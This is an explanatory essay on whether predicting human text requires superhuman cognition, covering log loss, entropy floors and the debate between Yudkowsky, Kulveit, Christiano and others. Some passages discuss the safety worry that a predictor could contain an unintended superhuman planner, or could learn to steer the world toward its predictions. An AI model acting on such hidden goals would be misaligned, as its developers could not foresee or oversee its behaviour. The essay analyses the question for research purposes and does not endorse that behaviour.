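# Whether accurate prediction of humans requires superhuman cognition inside the predictor

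## What predicting a person involves, and what superhuman could mean

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Developers build one by training a neural network on a large body of writing, most of it by people, and the same method works on other records of human behavior, such as chess games. Researchers in AI safety disagree about what this training leads to as the predictions improve. Some expect a system that learns from people to end up thinking at roughly their level. Others hold that predicting people accurately is harder than being a person, and that a good enough predictor would need cognition beyond the human range, perhaps including a planner its developers didn't intend. This matters for safety because imitating people looks like one of the less dangerous ways to build a capable system, and it would look more dangerous if the imitation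 relied on superhuman planning.

### From records of behavior to an imitator

A predictor learns from a record of contexts and what a person did in each. In text, the context is everything written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) describes the training of a neural network in these terms. The developer feeds in a historical context, and the network returns a probability for each possible action. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the action the person actually took slightly more probable. The process repeats with the next example. Each run of the network from context to probabilities, called a forward pass, has a fixed number of serial steps because it uses the same stack of layers however hard the next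 word is to predict.

The result is a predictor, a system that assigns probabilities to what a person will write or do next and is scored against what actually happened. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains how to generate text with a predictor by drawing a word at random according to the predicted probabilities, appending it to the context, running the network again, and repeating. Drawing words this way is called sampling. The alternative is to take the most likely option every time. A predictor used in either way is an imitator, and the people whose behavior it trained on are its demonstrators.

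How an imitator chooses from a predictor's probabilities affects how closely it matches the writer. Suppose a writer would pick a certain word 8 percent of the time and another word more often. An imitator that samples from accurate probabilities also picks the first word 8 percent of the time, while one that always takes the likeliest word never picks it, even though both use the same predictor.

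The generator of a piece of data is the whole process that produced it, which can include more than the demonstrator. The generator of a diary entry may be little more than the writer, but the generator of a match report also includes the match, because the players determined the final score that the reporter wrote down. A predictor of the report has to assign probabilities to the score as well as to the prose.

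Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that training a language model to predict the next token is a special case of behavior cloning, the most basic algorithm in imitation learning. Other researchers have used behavior cloning to train self-driving cars on the actions of human drivers. Arbital's *How common is imitation?* also counts object recognition, translation and voice transcription as imitation, because systems for these tasks copy human labelers, translators and transcribers.

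When a model is trained to predict people, its context is always something a person really produced, but when it imitates them, its context soon includes its own earlier output, mistakes included. Rohatgi and colleagues study when such mistakes compound. If training can reach a model that exactly matches the demonstrator, the quality of outputs need not fall as they get longer. For the case where training can reach only a near match, they construct examples in which the trained model's distance from the demonstrator, measured on whole sequences, grows in proportion to length, although a much closer model was available. Networks of limited capacity trained on all the text of the internet can plausibly reach only a near match. A good score on single tokens is therefore only partial evidence that a model imitates well over many pages.

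### Log loss and the entropy floor

The usual score in this kind of training is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually came next. In base 2, the loss is measured in bits. If the predictor gave the actual word a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit; at one quarter it is 2 bits, and at 1 in 1,024 it is 10 bits. At zero the loss is infinite, so if the predictor rules out a word that then appears even once, its average loss is infinite too.

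Jurafsky and Martin illustrate next-word prediction with the opening "So long and thanks for" and four possible next words, each with a probability. Suppose these probabilities exactly match how often a certain writer would choose each word. One predictor gives the same probabilities. Another is overconfident. It ranks the right word first but gives it far too much probability and divides the rest evenly among the other three.

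| Next word | Writer's probability | Matching predictor's loss (bits) | Overconfident predictor's probability | Overconfident predictor's loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| the | 0.33 | 1.60 | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| your | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| that | 0.08 | 3.64 | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| Average | | 1.75 | | 2.52 |

The average weights each loss by how often the writer picks the word. The matching predictor's average is 0.44 × 1.18 + 0.33 × 1.60 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.08 × 3.64 = 1.75 bits. The overconfident predictor has a lower loss when the word is "all", but a higher loss the other 56 percent of the time.

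No predictor with the same information can average less than 1.75 bits here. That minimum is the entropy floor, and it comes from the writer's own variability. The remaining 0.77 bits of the overconfident predictor's loss are a penalty for the mismatch between its probabilities and the true ones. The split holds in general. Write *p* for the true probabilities and *q* for the predictor's, and sum over the possible words *w*:

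$$-\sum_w p(w)\log_2 q(w) \;=\; -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w) \;+\; \sum_w p(w)\log_2 \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The left side is the average log loss. The first sum on the right is the entropy floor, which does not depend on the predictor. The last sum is the mismatch penalty, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every word. A predictor therefore minimizes log loss by reporting the true probabilities. If the writer misspells a word one time in twelve, the best predictor gives the misspelling a probability of one in twelve. This is also why *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) can treat behavior cloning with log loss as maximum likelihood estimation, the standard statistical method of choosing the model that makes the recorded data most probable.

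A cruder measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the predictor's first-ranked option occurred. Both predictors in the table rank "all" first, so both are right 44 percent of the time and top-1 accuracy does not distinguish them. No predictor could score higher with this information, so 44 percent does not indicate a poor one.

The words "with this information" matter in that sentence because more information can lower the floor. Suppose the four probabilities are an average over two equally common kinds of writer. Fans of Douglas Adams, whose novel *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish* the phrase recalls, continue with "all" 80 percent of the time, "the" 14 percent, "your" 4 percent and "that" 2 percent. For everybody else the figures are 8, 52, 26 and 14 percent. The averages are still 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. But a predictor that can identify the kind of writer from earlier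 pages faces a floor of 0.95 bits for the fans and 1.68 for the rest, an average of 1.32 instead of 1.75. The writers are no more regular than before, but some of what looked like chance was missing information about who was writing.

Claude Shannon measured the same effect on printed English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He asked a subject to guess a text letter by letter, given a known number of preceding letters. With no preceding letters, the best first guess is a space, which is right about 18 percent of the time. With 100 letters known, the subject's first guess was right in 80 of 100 cases. Shannon also estimated the entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the next letter. It was about 4 bits with no context, based on letter frequencies, and between 0.6 and 1.3 bits with 100 letters known, based on the subject's guesses. The samples were small, and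 he applied a lower bound derived for an ideal predictor to human guesses, relying on rough calculations that the error would not matter. But he also proved that an ideal predictor's chance of being right within any given number of guesses never falls when it sees more of the preceding text, so the direction of the effect is not in doubt.

Shannon's figures describe English text given some letters of context. The floor for one known author might be a good deal lower, because a predictor could also use the author's habits, opinions and earlier writing. Nobody can calculate the floor from a training run, because a run gives only the total loss, and separating the floor from the rest of the loss requires the true probabilities. The floor also doesn't measure how much computation a predictor would need to reach it, which could be a great deal for some texts.

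### Writing a plausible line and predicting the actual one

Predicting how someone finished a letter from its first half is a different task from writing a plausible ending. Thousands of endings would be plausible, but a predictor is scored on the probability it assigned in advance to the one the sender actually wrote.

If each word of a 100-word passage carries the 1.75 bits of uncertainty given above, a perfect predictor has an average log loss of 175 bits on the passage. This corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in 10^53 for the words the writer actually chose. Sampling from that predictor one word at a time produces a passage with exactly the writer's statistics, but it will almost certainly be a different passage. A predictor can therefore sound like someone even though it will almost certainly fail to predict exactly what they will write.

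Some methods train for plausibility directly. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces examples and a second, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first succeeds when the discriminator can't tell the difference. A commenter in the discussion of *imitation learning considered unsafe* proposed a similar standard for human imitation: no judge from a specified class, with specified information, should be able to distinguish the imitator from the person. This standard is looser than log loss, because missing any regularity in the person's behavior raises the average log loss, even if no judge could detect the error.

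*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) distinguishes imitation learning from using a predictive model to predict humans. It argues that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the ability of the people it trained on. A predictive model might produce work beyond that of anyone in its data, because its user can ask what a person who does not yet exist would write, but it still could not exceed what some conceivable human could do. The distinction lies in what the user asks the system, and the training may be identical.

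### Three meanings of superhuman cognition

The word "superhuman" hides a good part of the disagreement, because it can describe at least three properties of a predictor.

One meaning is superhuman prediction, which is giving better probabilities for what people do next than people can give. Researchers can test this directly by comparing scores, provided the comparison is fair. More information reduces the lowest achievable prediction error, so a model that has read a writer's collected letters has an advantage over a stranger who has seen one paragraph, even if the model reasons no better. The result also depends on who the human competitor is (a passer-by, a trained guesser, the writer's sister) and what aids the competitor has. Shannon, for example, let his subject use a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies for part of his experiment.

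A system could also be superhuman in knowledge or skill, meaning that it has more knowledge than its demonstrators or performs better than they do at the same tasks. A model that learned chess from club players and plays better than all of them would qualify. In a weaker sense, so would a model that learned facts from a million writers and holds more of them than any one writer did, even if each fact was already known to at least one of the writers.

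A network does superhuman planning if it internally searches over possible actions or outcomes for those that score well on some objective, and does so beyond human level. A trained network that does any such search is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, but its planning need not be superhuman. Cohen and Hutter distinguish the means-end reasoning that people do, which they describe as a bit lazy though of fairly high quality, from an optimal kind that would use every available resource. A model of a person planning a holiday might contain only the human kind.

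Writers on the subject sometimes treat these kinds of superhuman ability as one. In the forum dialogue *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu and habryka discuss whether a model trained on human text would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output matched human output. habryka answers that he would expect many vastly superhuman capabilities, and gives memorized facts, next-token prediction and speed at writing code as examples. These examples cover knowledge, prediction and skill, but not planning. One could accept all of them and still doubt that the model plans better than a person, or plans at all.

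Superhuman prediction does not by itself imply the other two. A program could do nothing but count how often each member of a beginners' chess club plays each reply to each opening move. Given a few thousand score sheets, it could well predict those replies better than a grandmaster who has an hour to read the same sheets, yet it would have no skill at chess and would plan nothing. Whether counting and more elaborate methods of the same kind can achieve very low loss on difficult human behavior is a separate question, which depends on what predicting that behavior requires and how the network does it. Superhuman planning does not imply superhuman prediction either, since a chess engine that plans far beyond human level may predict a beginner's moves poorly.

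In January 2019, machine learning researcher David Krueger raised the worry about planning in a short post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, and said that a number of people had probably had the thought before without writing it up. The claim about the difficulty of prediction is best known from *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, an April 2023 essay by AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

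## The view that predicting people is harder than being one

Yudkowsky was answering a common argument about GPTs, OpenAI's language models. According to this argument, people wrote the text that the models learn from, so copying it should require no ability that people lack, and the models should level off at about human level. Cleo Nardo had answered the same argument in an earlier post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* Nardo heard it from someone at a housewarming party and suspected that many people assume it.

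Yudkowsky's essay makes three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that the training objective does not cap performance at human ability, so a model that predicts as well as the best person would still lower its loss by improving. The second is that predicting people is harder than being one. The third is that a system that becomes good at predicting people will think in ways unlike ours. Most of his examples support the first claim much more than the other two.

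Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. He then asks whether this would take more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. The internet probably includes a list of large numbers followed by their prime factors. Making the list only requires multiplying primes, but predicting the factors requires factoring each product, which is hard. Yudkowsky grants that GPTs won't manage this for large primes, but one example is enough to establish his point that no law limits the intelligence a predictor needs to that of the generator.

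He then says that predicting a particular thing generally takes more intelligence than producing a realistic one. The example can't support a claim that broad, as the program that only counts a chess club's replies illustrates. How much extra ability prediction takes depends on the behavior being predicted.

### Errors and invented words

People don't plan their mistakes, but an accurate predictor has to give each mistake a high probability before it happens. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows you well enough to predict your errors and perform them when she plays you. Performing your errors doesn't mean that she is as error-prone as you are.

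Suppose a schoolboy always forgets to carry when he adds, so that he writes 75 as the sum of 47 and 38. A predictor could arrive at 75 by adding correctly and then adjusting for his habit, or by using his faulty method, which takes no more skill than he has. The actress example supports the no-ceiling claim by showing that an imitator's visible mistakes are a poor guide to its own limits, but it doesn't show that predicting mistakes always takes more ability than making them. The case for extra ability is stronger if the boy forgets to carry only when he is tired, because the predictor then has to infer from the rest of the page whether he is tired.

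Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to this point in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* lists several ways an AI might come to make fewer mistakes than people. One is that the machinery that predicts human mistakes may never have been prone to them.

In the essay's other example about individuals, somebody asks you to make up random words, and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." This takes you almost no effort. Yudkowsky then imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything you have posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a 20 percent probability of coming next. He says explicitly that GPTs were not at this level. That mind's log loss on the word would be about 2.3 bits, compared with about 20 bits for a predictor that gave it one chance in a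 million.

The hard part of predicting a speaker is working out who they are. Guessing an invented word would take a far more exact idea of the speaker than recognizing a Douglas Adams fan does, and the speaker never has to infer their own identity. Yudkowsky uses the example to argue against the view that a language model is a simulator, a system with a general ability to run any character and a modest extra step that selects which one. He guesses that selecting the character is noticeably harder mental work than saying "mongo" once the character is fixed. He compares this to a person predicting how to chip a flint handaxe, who is not mostly behaving like a handaxe while some weaker process decides which handaxe to be.

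I would put less weight on "mongo" than the essay does, because the speaker's advantage is largely one of access.

You say the word easily because your own brain produces it, which a far more intelligent stranger doesn't have. If the choice depended on momentary noise in your nervous system that left no trace in your posts, the entropy floor for the word would be high, and no predictor would reach 20 percent, however intelligent it was. The example supports the no-ceiling claim only to the extent that people's inventions follow from what is on record.

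### Text that records events

Much of the difficulty in predicting news stories and the results sections of scientific papers comes from the events they record, which Yudkowsky notes perhaps nobody was smart enough to predict. He cites a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. A commenter on Nardo's post observed that if people could predict results sections, they wouldn't have needed to run the experiments.

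Yudkowsky and Soares work through a medical case in *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, another page of the supplement. A doctor writes that a patient became confused and developed tremors on the third day, then reports the level of ammonia in the patient's blood. The doctor only has to copy down the measurement, but the model has to predict it. The model assigns a probability of 70 percent to "elevated", 20 percent to "normal" and the rest to other words. The word in the report is "normal", so the loss is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.5 if it had been "elevated". Training then shifts the network slightly toward "normal".

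A single report can adjust the model in the wrong direction, because sound medical judgment sometimes leads to a wrong prediction. Over many reports, the adjustments should favor whatever tracks the illness, and no step in the procedure depends on whether a doctor could have made the same prediction. This is the clearest support for the no-ceiling claim. But if the ammonia level depended on something the report never mentions, a better understanding of medicine would reduce prediction error only to the entropy floor.

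Writers still restate the argument. *Implications Of Predicting The Next Token*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, links to Yudkowsky's essay. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a mid-2026 issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, gives a version of the medical example and credits it to Yudkowsky and Soares. In this version, doctors are writing case histories of a new disease they don't understand. They record that a bat farmer arrived with a cough and later developed a fever. A model predicting the word "fever" can start from the fact that coughs and fevers often appear together in text. To keep getting more accurate, according to the newsletter, it must at some point build a theory of the disease, which could also predict what medicine will help.

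The step from accuracy to a theory is the weakest part of this argument. A model could learn that bat farmers with coughs tend to develop fevers just by counting cases. A theory would help in cases that counting doesn't cover, such as an unusual combination of exposure and symptoms, but only if the records held enough of them to affect training. The newsletter also describes an informal test in which an old Llama model from Facebook was asked how many faces each half of a cube has after a cut and answered three. It reports that modern models get this right, but they have also had other kinds of training, so the improvement can't be attributed to prediction alone.

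Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained only on texts from before 1601, which has to predict each position of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe wrote in his journal. Brahe never worked out the laws of planetary motion behind those positions, but Johannes Kepler later did, using Brahe's data. The AI would still have a lower loss if it could predict exactly when Mars would appear to reverse direction in the sky, so training would strengthen any part of it that could do this.

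It is less clear how far this would push the AI toward Kepler's discovery. Astronomers before Kepler already forecast these reversals with combinations of circles, so a predictor could do fairly well without his ellipses, and finding them would reduce only the remaining error. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention studies in which language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. A network can train for a long time without ever reaching an insight that would improve its predictions.

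Some of the supplement's examples require less of the predictor. In *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, a physics professor thinks silently about a student's question before giving an answer that appears in a transcript. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to predict a novel answer on its first appearance must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. Even if they are right, this shows only that the AI must match the professor. It could still exceed any one person by doing the same for many professors. A commenter on Nardo's post argued that a system that matched every expert in the expert's own field would be far more capable than any of them.

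### Nardo's chess engines

Nardo argues that the process behind internet text includes everything the writers interact with. Nardo prefers to imagine that the whole universe wrote the internet and that people are the parts of it that touch the keyboard. This is a reply to the view that a model of the text needs, at most, to model the people who wrote it. On that view, the model has no use for the genome of the next pandemic virus, because nobody knows the genome and it doesn't appear in the text. The same goes for proofs that no mathematician can find.

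Suppose the text includes many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Someone typed or pasted the games in, but that person's skill at chess has no effect on the moves. A model that could play at Stockfish's level would predict those moves better and so have a lower loss.

Nardo gives two definitions of what it would mean for the model to have learned chess. Under the first, the network's parameters contain a circuit that works as a chess engine. Under the second, someone can use the model to build a short and fast chess engine. This engine prompts the model with the opening moves of what the prompt describes as a complete game between two Stockfish engines, plays the move the model predicts, and repeats. Anyone with access to the model could test whether it meets the second definition, but passing wouldn't reveal how the network chose its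 moves.

This is a sound reply to the argument that human authorship sets a limit. It is weaker evidence about predicting people, because the moves came from a machine that was already superhuman. Training on beginners' games would reward the model for predicting beginners' moves, including their blunders.

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to a game, Go. They point out that AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, learned from human games and from playing itself, and beat a human champion in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, released the next year, used no human games and surpassed the top players after three days. These programs show that machines can go beyond human play, but both improved through self-play, where the feedback came from winning and losing, so they don't show what training on human moves alone would have produced.

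None of these writers claims that prediction training is bound to produce superhuman ability in practice. Nardo allows that language models' architecture may be unable to contain a good chess engine. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the adequacy of current architectures, training methods and data as a separate question, and in early 2025 they judged that language models still fell slightly short. They later added a note that AI systems had begun to do novel mathematical work.

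### Whether the task is harder than being human

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs train on a task harder than being an actual human. This comparison is problematic because being human has no obvious top score. One reader objected in a 2024 comment that more intelligent people are better at predicting what happens to them, achieving their goals and leaving descendants. Whichever of these is the human task, greater than human intelligence would improve performance on it, as it would on the GPTs' task.

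Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the contrast between predicting people and being one. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain learns by constantly trying to predict its next sensory input and adjusting its connections toward whatever would have predicted it best. Alexander considers this a very close but inexact analogue of next-token prediction. If the theory is right, people also face a prediction task that they perform far from perfectly, and it is hard to see why predicting text perfectly should be harder than predicting sensory input perfectly.

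The comparison makes sense if one side of it is a fixed level of performance. Another commenter took Yudkowsky to mean that predicting people is harder than doing the human task only as well as humans do, and Yudkowsky confirmed this reading. But the same commenter noted that, read this way, the statement is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi, because people could do better at all of them. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, rejected the comparison between the two tasks but did not dispute the no-ceiling claim.

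Yudkowsky is right on the reading he confirmed, but on that reading the claim about difficulty adds little to the claim that there is no ceiling. Predicting text perfectly takes more than human ability, but the essay gives no way to measure how far above human ability a merely good score lies.

### Whether the thinking would be unlike ours

Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs thought the way people do, since their task is both different from being human and harder. The difference matters more to this conclusion than the difficulty, as the 2024 commenter pointed out. A harder version of a familiar task might only require more of the same thinking.

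The actress has to work out an error that the person simply makes, and a GPT gets a fixed number of serial steps to predict text that someone may have composed over hours. Yudkowsky also mentions that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters, works differently from natural selection, though his argument doesn't depend on this. These differences are good reasons to doubt that a network copies all of human thought. It might still copy a great deal of it, wherever running something like the human steps predicts the result with the least computation, as with the boy's faulty addition.

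The essay's title goes further still by calling GPTs predictors and not imitators, and the last line adds that they are not simulators either. The 2024 commenter called this a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim while leaving readers with a bolder one. Yudkowsky shows that the training task is a prediction task. Whether "predictor" also best describes the trained network depends on what the network has learned to do internally, and the commenter considered that open to debate. The complaint seems fair, because nearly all of the essay's examples concern what training rewards. The commenter also thought that Nardo's post made the defensible points better, and that the whole question was losing practical importance as developers added synthetic data and training on human feedback.

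Yudkowsky and Soares agree that modern models are more than predictors. They write that only early models, such as GPT-2 and the first GPT-3, were trained exclusively on prediction. The arguments above therefore apply directly to base models, and to later systems only through what they keep from their first stage of training.

On the same page they go beyond the 2023 essay, toward planning. They think even pure prediction would probably lead a network to develop internal parts that steer, because predicting a complicated world means directing attention to the most relevant parts of each problem. This is a conjecture, and directing attention within a prediction falls short of planning. They add that the best way to predict something is often to steer the world toward the prediction, and compare this to a scientist designing a new experiment. A base model can't do this in training, because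 the text it has to predict already exists.

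## The view that a limited predictor need not surpass the people it predicts

Jan Kulveit and Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, both replied to Yudkowsky's essay within a day. Both accept that predicting human text perfectly would take far more than human ability, but they doubt that this implies much about networks of limited size, whose predictions are far from perfect. Some specialists in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error on rewards, make the stronger claim that a system that learns only from people will stay near human level. A person could hold any one of these views and reject the others, though the views are easy to confuse.

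### Spending limited computation

Kulveit, like Alexander, starts from the brain's own task of predicting its sensory input. He argues that, with unlimited resources, either this task or predicting the internet would amount to understanding everything that can be understood about the observable universe. His example is a friend who analyzed Large Hadron Collider data for the paper that reported the Higgs boson. The data came from vast numbers of particle collisions, filtered through detectors and computers, and the friend's brain needed some model of all this to do the work. This input was very hard to predict, but nobody takes that as evidence that the friend's brain was superhuman.

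Kulveit also mentions people who try to predict winning lottery numbers. An observer can learn almost nothing about their minds from the difficulty of the task. Later he set another commenter the task of proving P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in mathematics, within five minutes for a million dollars, and doubted that this had made the commenter any smarter.

The commenter answered that they had predicted their sensory input rather well during those five minutes, having spent most of them in a quiet room thinking about a reply. On this view, brains and language models may face equally hard tasks in the limit, but the tasks they actually face are different. That is true, but it doesn't show that a system given a hard task must be clever. Most text is also easy to predict, and a model can do well on the easy part while failing on the rest.

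Kulveit says that people and models differ in the data they predict, their architecture and their limits, but that both face the problem of using limited computation to reduce prediction error the most, which he calls cognitive economy. Suppose a network has room to learn either a habit of phrasing or a method for factoring the large numbers in Yudkowsky's list, but not both. The habit matters once in 1,000 tokens and reduces prediction error by 2 bits each time, while the factoring method matters once in a billion tokens and reduces it by 30 bits. Averaged over all tokens, the reduction is 0.002 bits for the habit and 0.00000003 bits for the factoring method, so the habit improves prediction more than 60,000 times as much, although factoring is a much more impressive skill.

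Kulveit applies the same reasoning to human mistakes, which he roughly divides into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that led to it, as with the schoolboy who never carries digits. A random error, like a lottery number, can't be predicted individually, so the best a predictor can do is learn how often such errors occur.

Some errors fall between these two kinds because they have a cause that takes work to trace, such as the boy's slips when he is tired. Kulveit's argument doesn't settle how common they are. It only implies that a predictor won't work on them while it has easier ways to lower its loss. He treats "mongo" as an extreme case. A mind that gave the invented word a 20 percent probability would need so much data and computation that he places it far beyond superintelligence. He thinks a smart but limited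 mind would spend little effort on text that follows a cue such as "this is a list of random numbers".

Another commenter pointed out that the loss weights every token equally. In a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, readers care whether the model knows which country Nairobi is the capital of, but training gives the words "rainy" and "capital" equal weight. The commenter concluded that tests built around human interests underrate the models. The observation also fits Kulveit's argument, because it means a network may use much of its capacity on regularities that have little to do with what people call intelligence.

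Kulveit called GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, superhuman in width because it models the written output of all humanity. One person would do badly at that, just as one person would do worse than Amazon's software at recommending products to a hundred million customers. But the person might still do better for one customer they had studied closely. Kulveit guessed that if everyone on Earth studied one other person and read everything that person wrote, humanity would predict text significantly better than GPT-4. Nobody can run that experiment, but it illustrates how a predictor can have superhuman breadth and still model each individual rather shallowly.

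The argument does not establish a fixed limit on ability. A larger network has room to learn the habit and, eventually, rarer and harder things. Kulveit himself wrote that the scary difference between models and brains is that brains don't multiply their size every few months.

Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed less than Kulveit thought. He had said only that being an actual human is not enough to solve a GPT's task, not that the task is harder than any task one could ascribe to a brain. He was arguing against the common belief that copying human text can't take a model past human level. Another commenter had heard this belief from skilled engineers at Google.

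Kulveit agreed that the belief is false and said that Nardo's post had already refuted it correctly. He still objected to the word "harder", because people would fail at GPT-4's task at GPT-4's level and GPT-4 would fail at the tasks humans do, so neither task ranks above the other. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and a person can't, but that doesn't make the phone more intelligent. Yudkowsky's reply defends the no-ceiling claim well, but it leaves open how far, if at all, a real network will exceed human level.

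### What shaped a network and how it thinks

Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people who dismiss language models as mere next-token predictors make the related mistake of confusing the process that shaped a system with the thoughts the system has. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, he points out, yet a person doing arithmetic is thinking about neither, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy.

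Prediction shapes the brain at a level below evolution. In Alexander's admittedly oversimplified account, a child learns addition partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Doing a sum later doesn't feel like predicting a teacher. In the same way, next-token prediction can build a network whose internal work has nothing to do with estimating which token is likely to come next.

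As evidence, Alexander cites an Anthropic study of how its language model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude has to track how many characters the line already contains. It does this with six internal dimensions, in which the possible counts lie along a helix-like curve, and it compares the current count with the length of the line by rotating such curves. A single dimension would be too coarse, while a separate one for each count would require 100 dimensions for lines of 100 characters. Alexander calls his own explanation half-hearted, but the main point here is that training on prediction produced a geometric way of counting characters instead of a table of word frequencies.

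If the training task doesn't determine how a model thinks, critics can't infer from the task that language models are shallow, and Yudkowsky can't infer from the task alone that their thinking is unlike ours. Alexander believes that people and AIs both do ordinary thinking, such as carrying the one in a sum, on top of strange low-level mechanisms, which he expects brains to have too. He offers much less evidence for the ordinary thinking than for the mechanisms. The line-break case is even slight evidence against it. A typist can see the margin coming, and software usually breaks lines automatically, so the model's counting probably doesn't copy anything the writers did in their heads.

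### In order to predict, or by way of predicting

Christiano accepts more of Yudkowsky's essay than Kulveit does. He agrees that a GPT is best thought of as a predictor, and he expects it to think in ways very unlike people and to become much smarter than them in the limit. But in his comment on the essay, he asks whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it. The loss function does not determine which.

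A network might predict what a writer will say about a problem by first solving the problem internally, so that its ability comes before the prediction. Alternatively, it might predict the first step of a person's reasoning, then the next step given the first, until the text reaches a conclusion. A model that predicts each line of a long division as a careful pupil would write it ends with the right quotient, even if it could never have produced the quotient in one step. Christiano's explanation is that the model has learned to copy useful steps, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons as when people take them.

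He proposes a comparison to find out which of these matters more. For example, a researcher could ask a model directly how a strike in a news story will end, then have it continue the notes of an analyst who reasons step by step about the employer's finances and the union's earlier disputes until the notes reach a forecast. If the notes yield better forecasts than the direct question, a significant part of the model's ability comes from predicting human thought. Christiano thought each method would be better in some ways. Direct prediction can use tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, but he expected copying human steps to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable tasks.

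The comparison is a good one, but if the model did better with notes, the result would be harder to interpret than it seems. Writing notes gives the model many more forward passes, and the extra computation might help even if the reasoning in the notes were poor. An experimenter could check this by having the model write equally long notes with no useful reasoning. Choosing a good next step might also take a lot of silent thinking, in which case the model's ability would come from both the notes and the silent thinking. The test is clearest on base models, because developers train many later models to reach correct answers through written reasoning, so that reasoning is no longer just a prediction of what a person would write.

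Kulveit was unsure how much GPT-4 had found clever methods independently because they helped it predict people, and how much it had picked up methods already reflected in human writing. He expected a mixture. Christiano thinks the balance shifts as predictors improve. In the limit, the only benefit a model would get from copying human steps is a tiny bit of extra computation. But he expects AI to transform the world well before that limit, so experiments have to settle the question for the systems that matter most.

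Christiano also doubts that calling the training task hard means much, since a model can keep improving at it almost indefinitely and GPT-4 was nowhere near the upper limit. Asked why difficulty shouldn't matter below that limit, he described a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard encryption scheme. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense this game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random wins a third of the time. If a trained system also wins a third of its games, the difficulty of perfect play is no evidence of its ability.

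Log loss gives the same result. A predictor that assigns one third to each of the opponent's moves has a loss of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per game, and one that breaks the encryption has a loss of zero. We should measure a predictor's skill by how far its loss falls below that of an easy strategy. Since assigning one third to each move is easy, a loss of 1.58 bits is no evidence of skill, but a loss of 1.2 would be startling.

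Unlike most text, the game allows almost no partial progress. A model that understands a little medicine can predict an ammonia measurement a little better, and understanding more lowers its loss further. Christiano's example therefore doesn't show that real predictors learn only easy strategies, but it does show that we have to measure how well a model predicts the hardest items in its data, not just point out that they are there. Christiano guesses that reaching GPT-4's loss is probably much easier than doing as well as people do at the human task, and that nearly perfect log loss is probably easier to reach than nearly perfect evolutionary fitness.

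### Whether human data cap ability

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* for a cap on what imitation can achieve, one that does not depend on limited computation. David Silver was a leading figure in the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They grant that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but say that imitation alone has not produced superhuman intelligence across many important subjects and probably can't.

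They want systems to learn mainly from experience, by acting and observing what follows. Two of their reasons are that the supply of human data good enough to improve a strong system is running out, and that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people have written so far. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program for formal mathematics. It started from about 100,000 human proofs, generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

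Silver and Sutton also imagine a system trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in things. One trained 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one trained 300 years ago to Newtonian mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Without such testing, Silver and Sutton write, a system becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

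Silver and Sutton's argument is persuasive about a system that copies explanations, but less so about a predictor whose data include observations. An ancient scribe who blamed a flood on a god might also have recorded the flood's height. The predictor has to assign probabilities to that height, and the scribe's explanation is little help in doing so. Likewise, it has to predict the position of Mars recorded in Brahe's journal. The argument is stronger where the decisive observation is missing from the records, since a base model in training can't run an experiment to get it.

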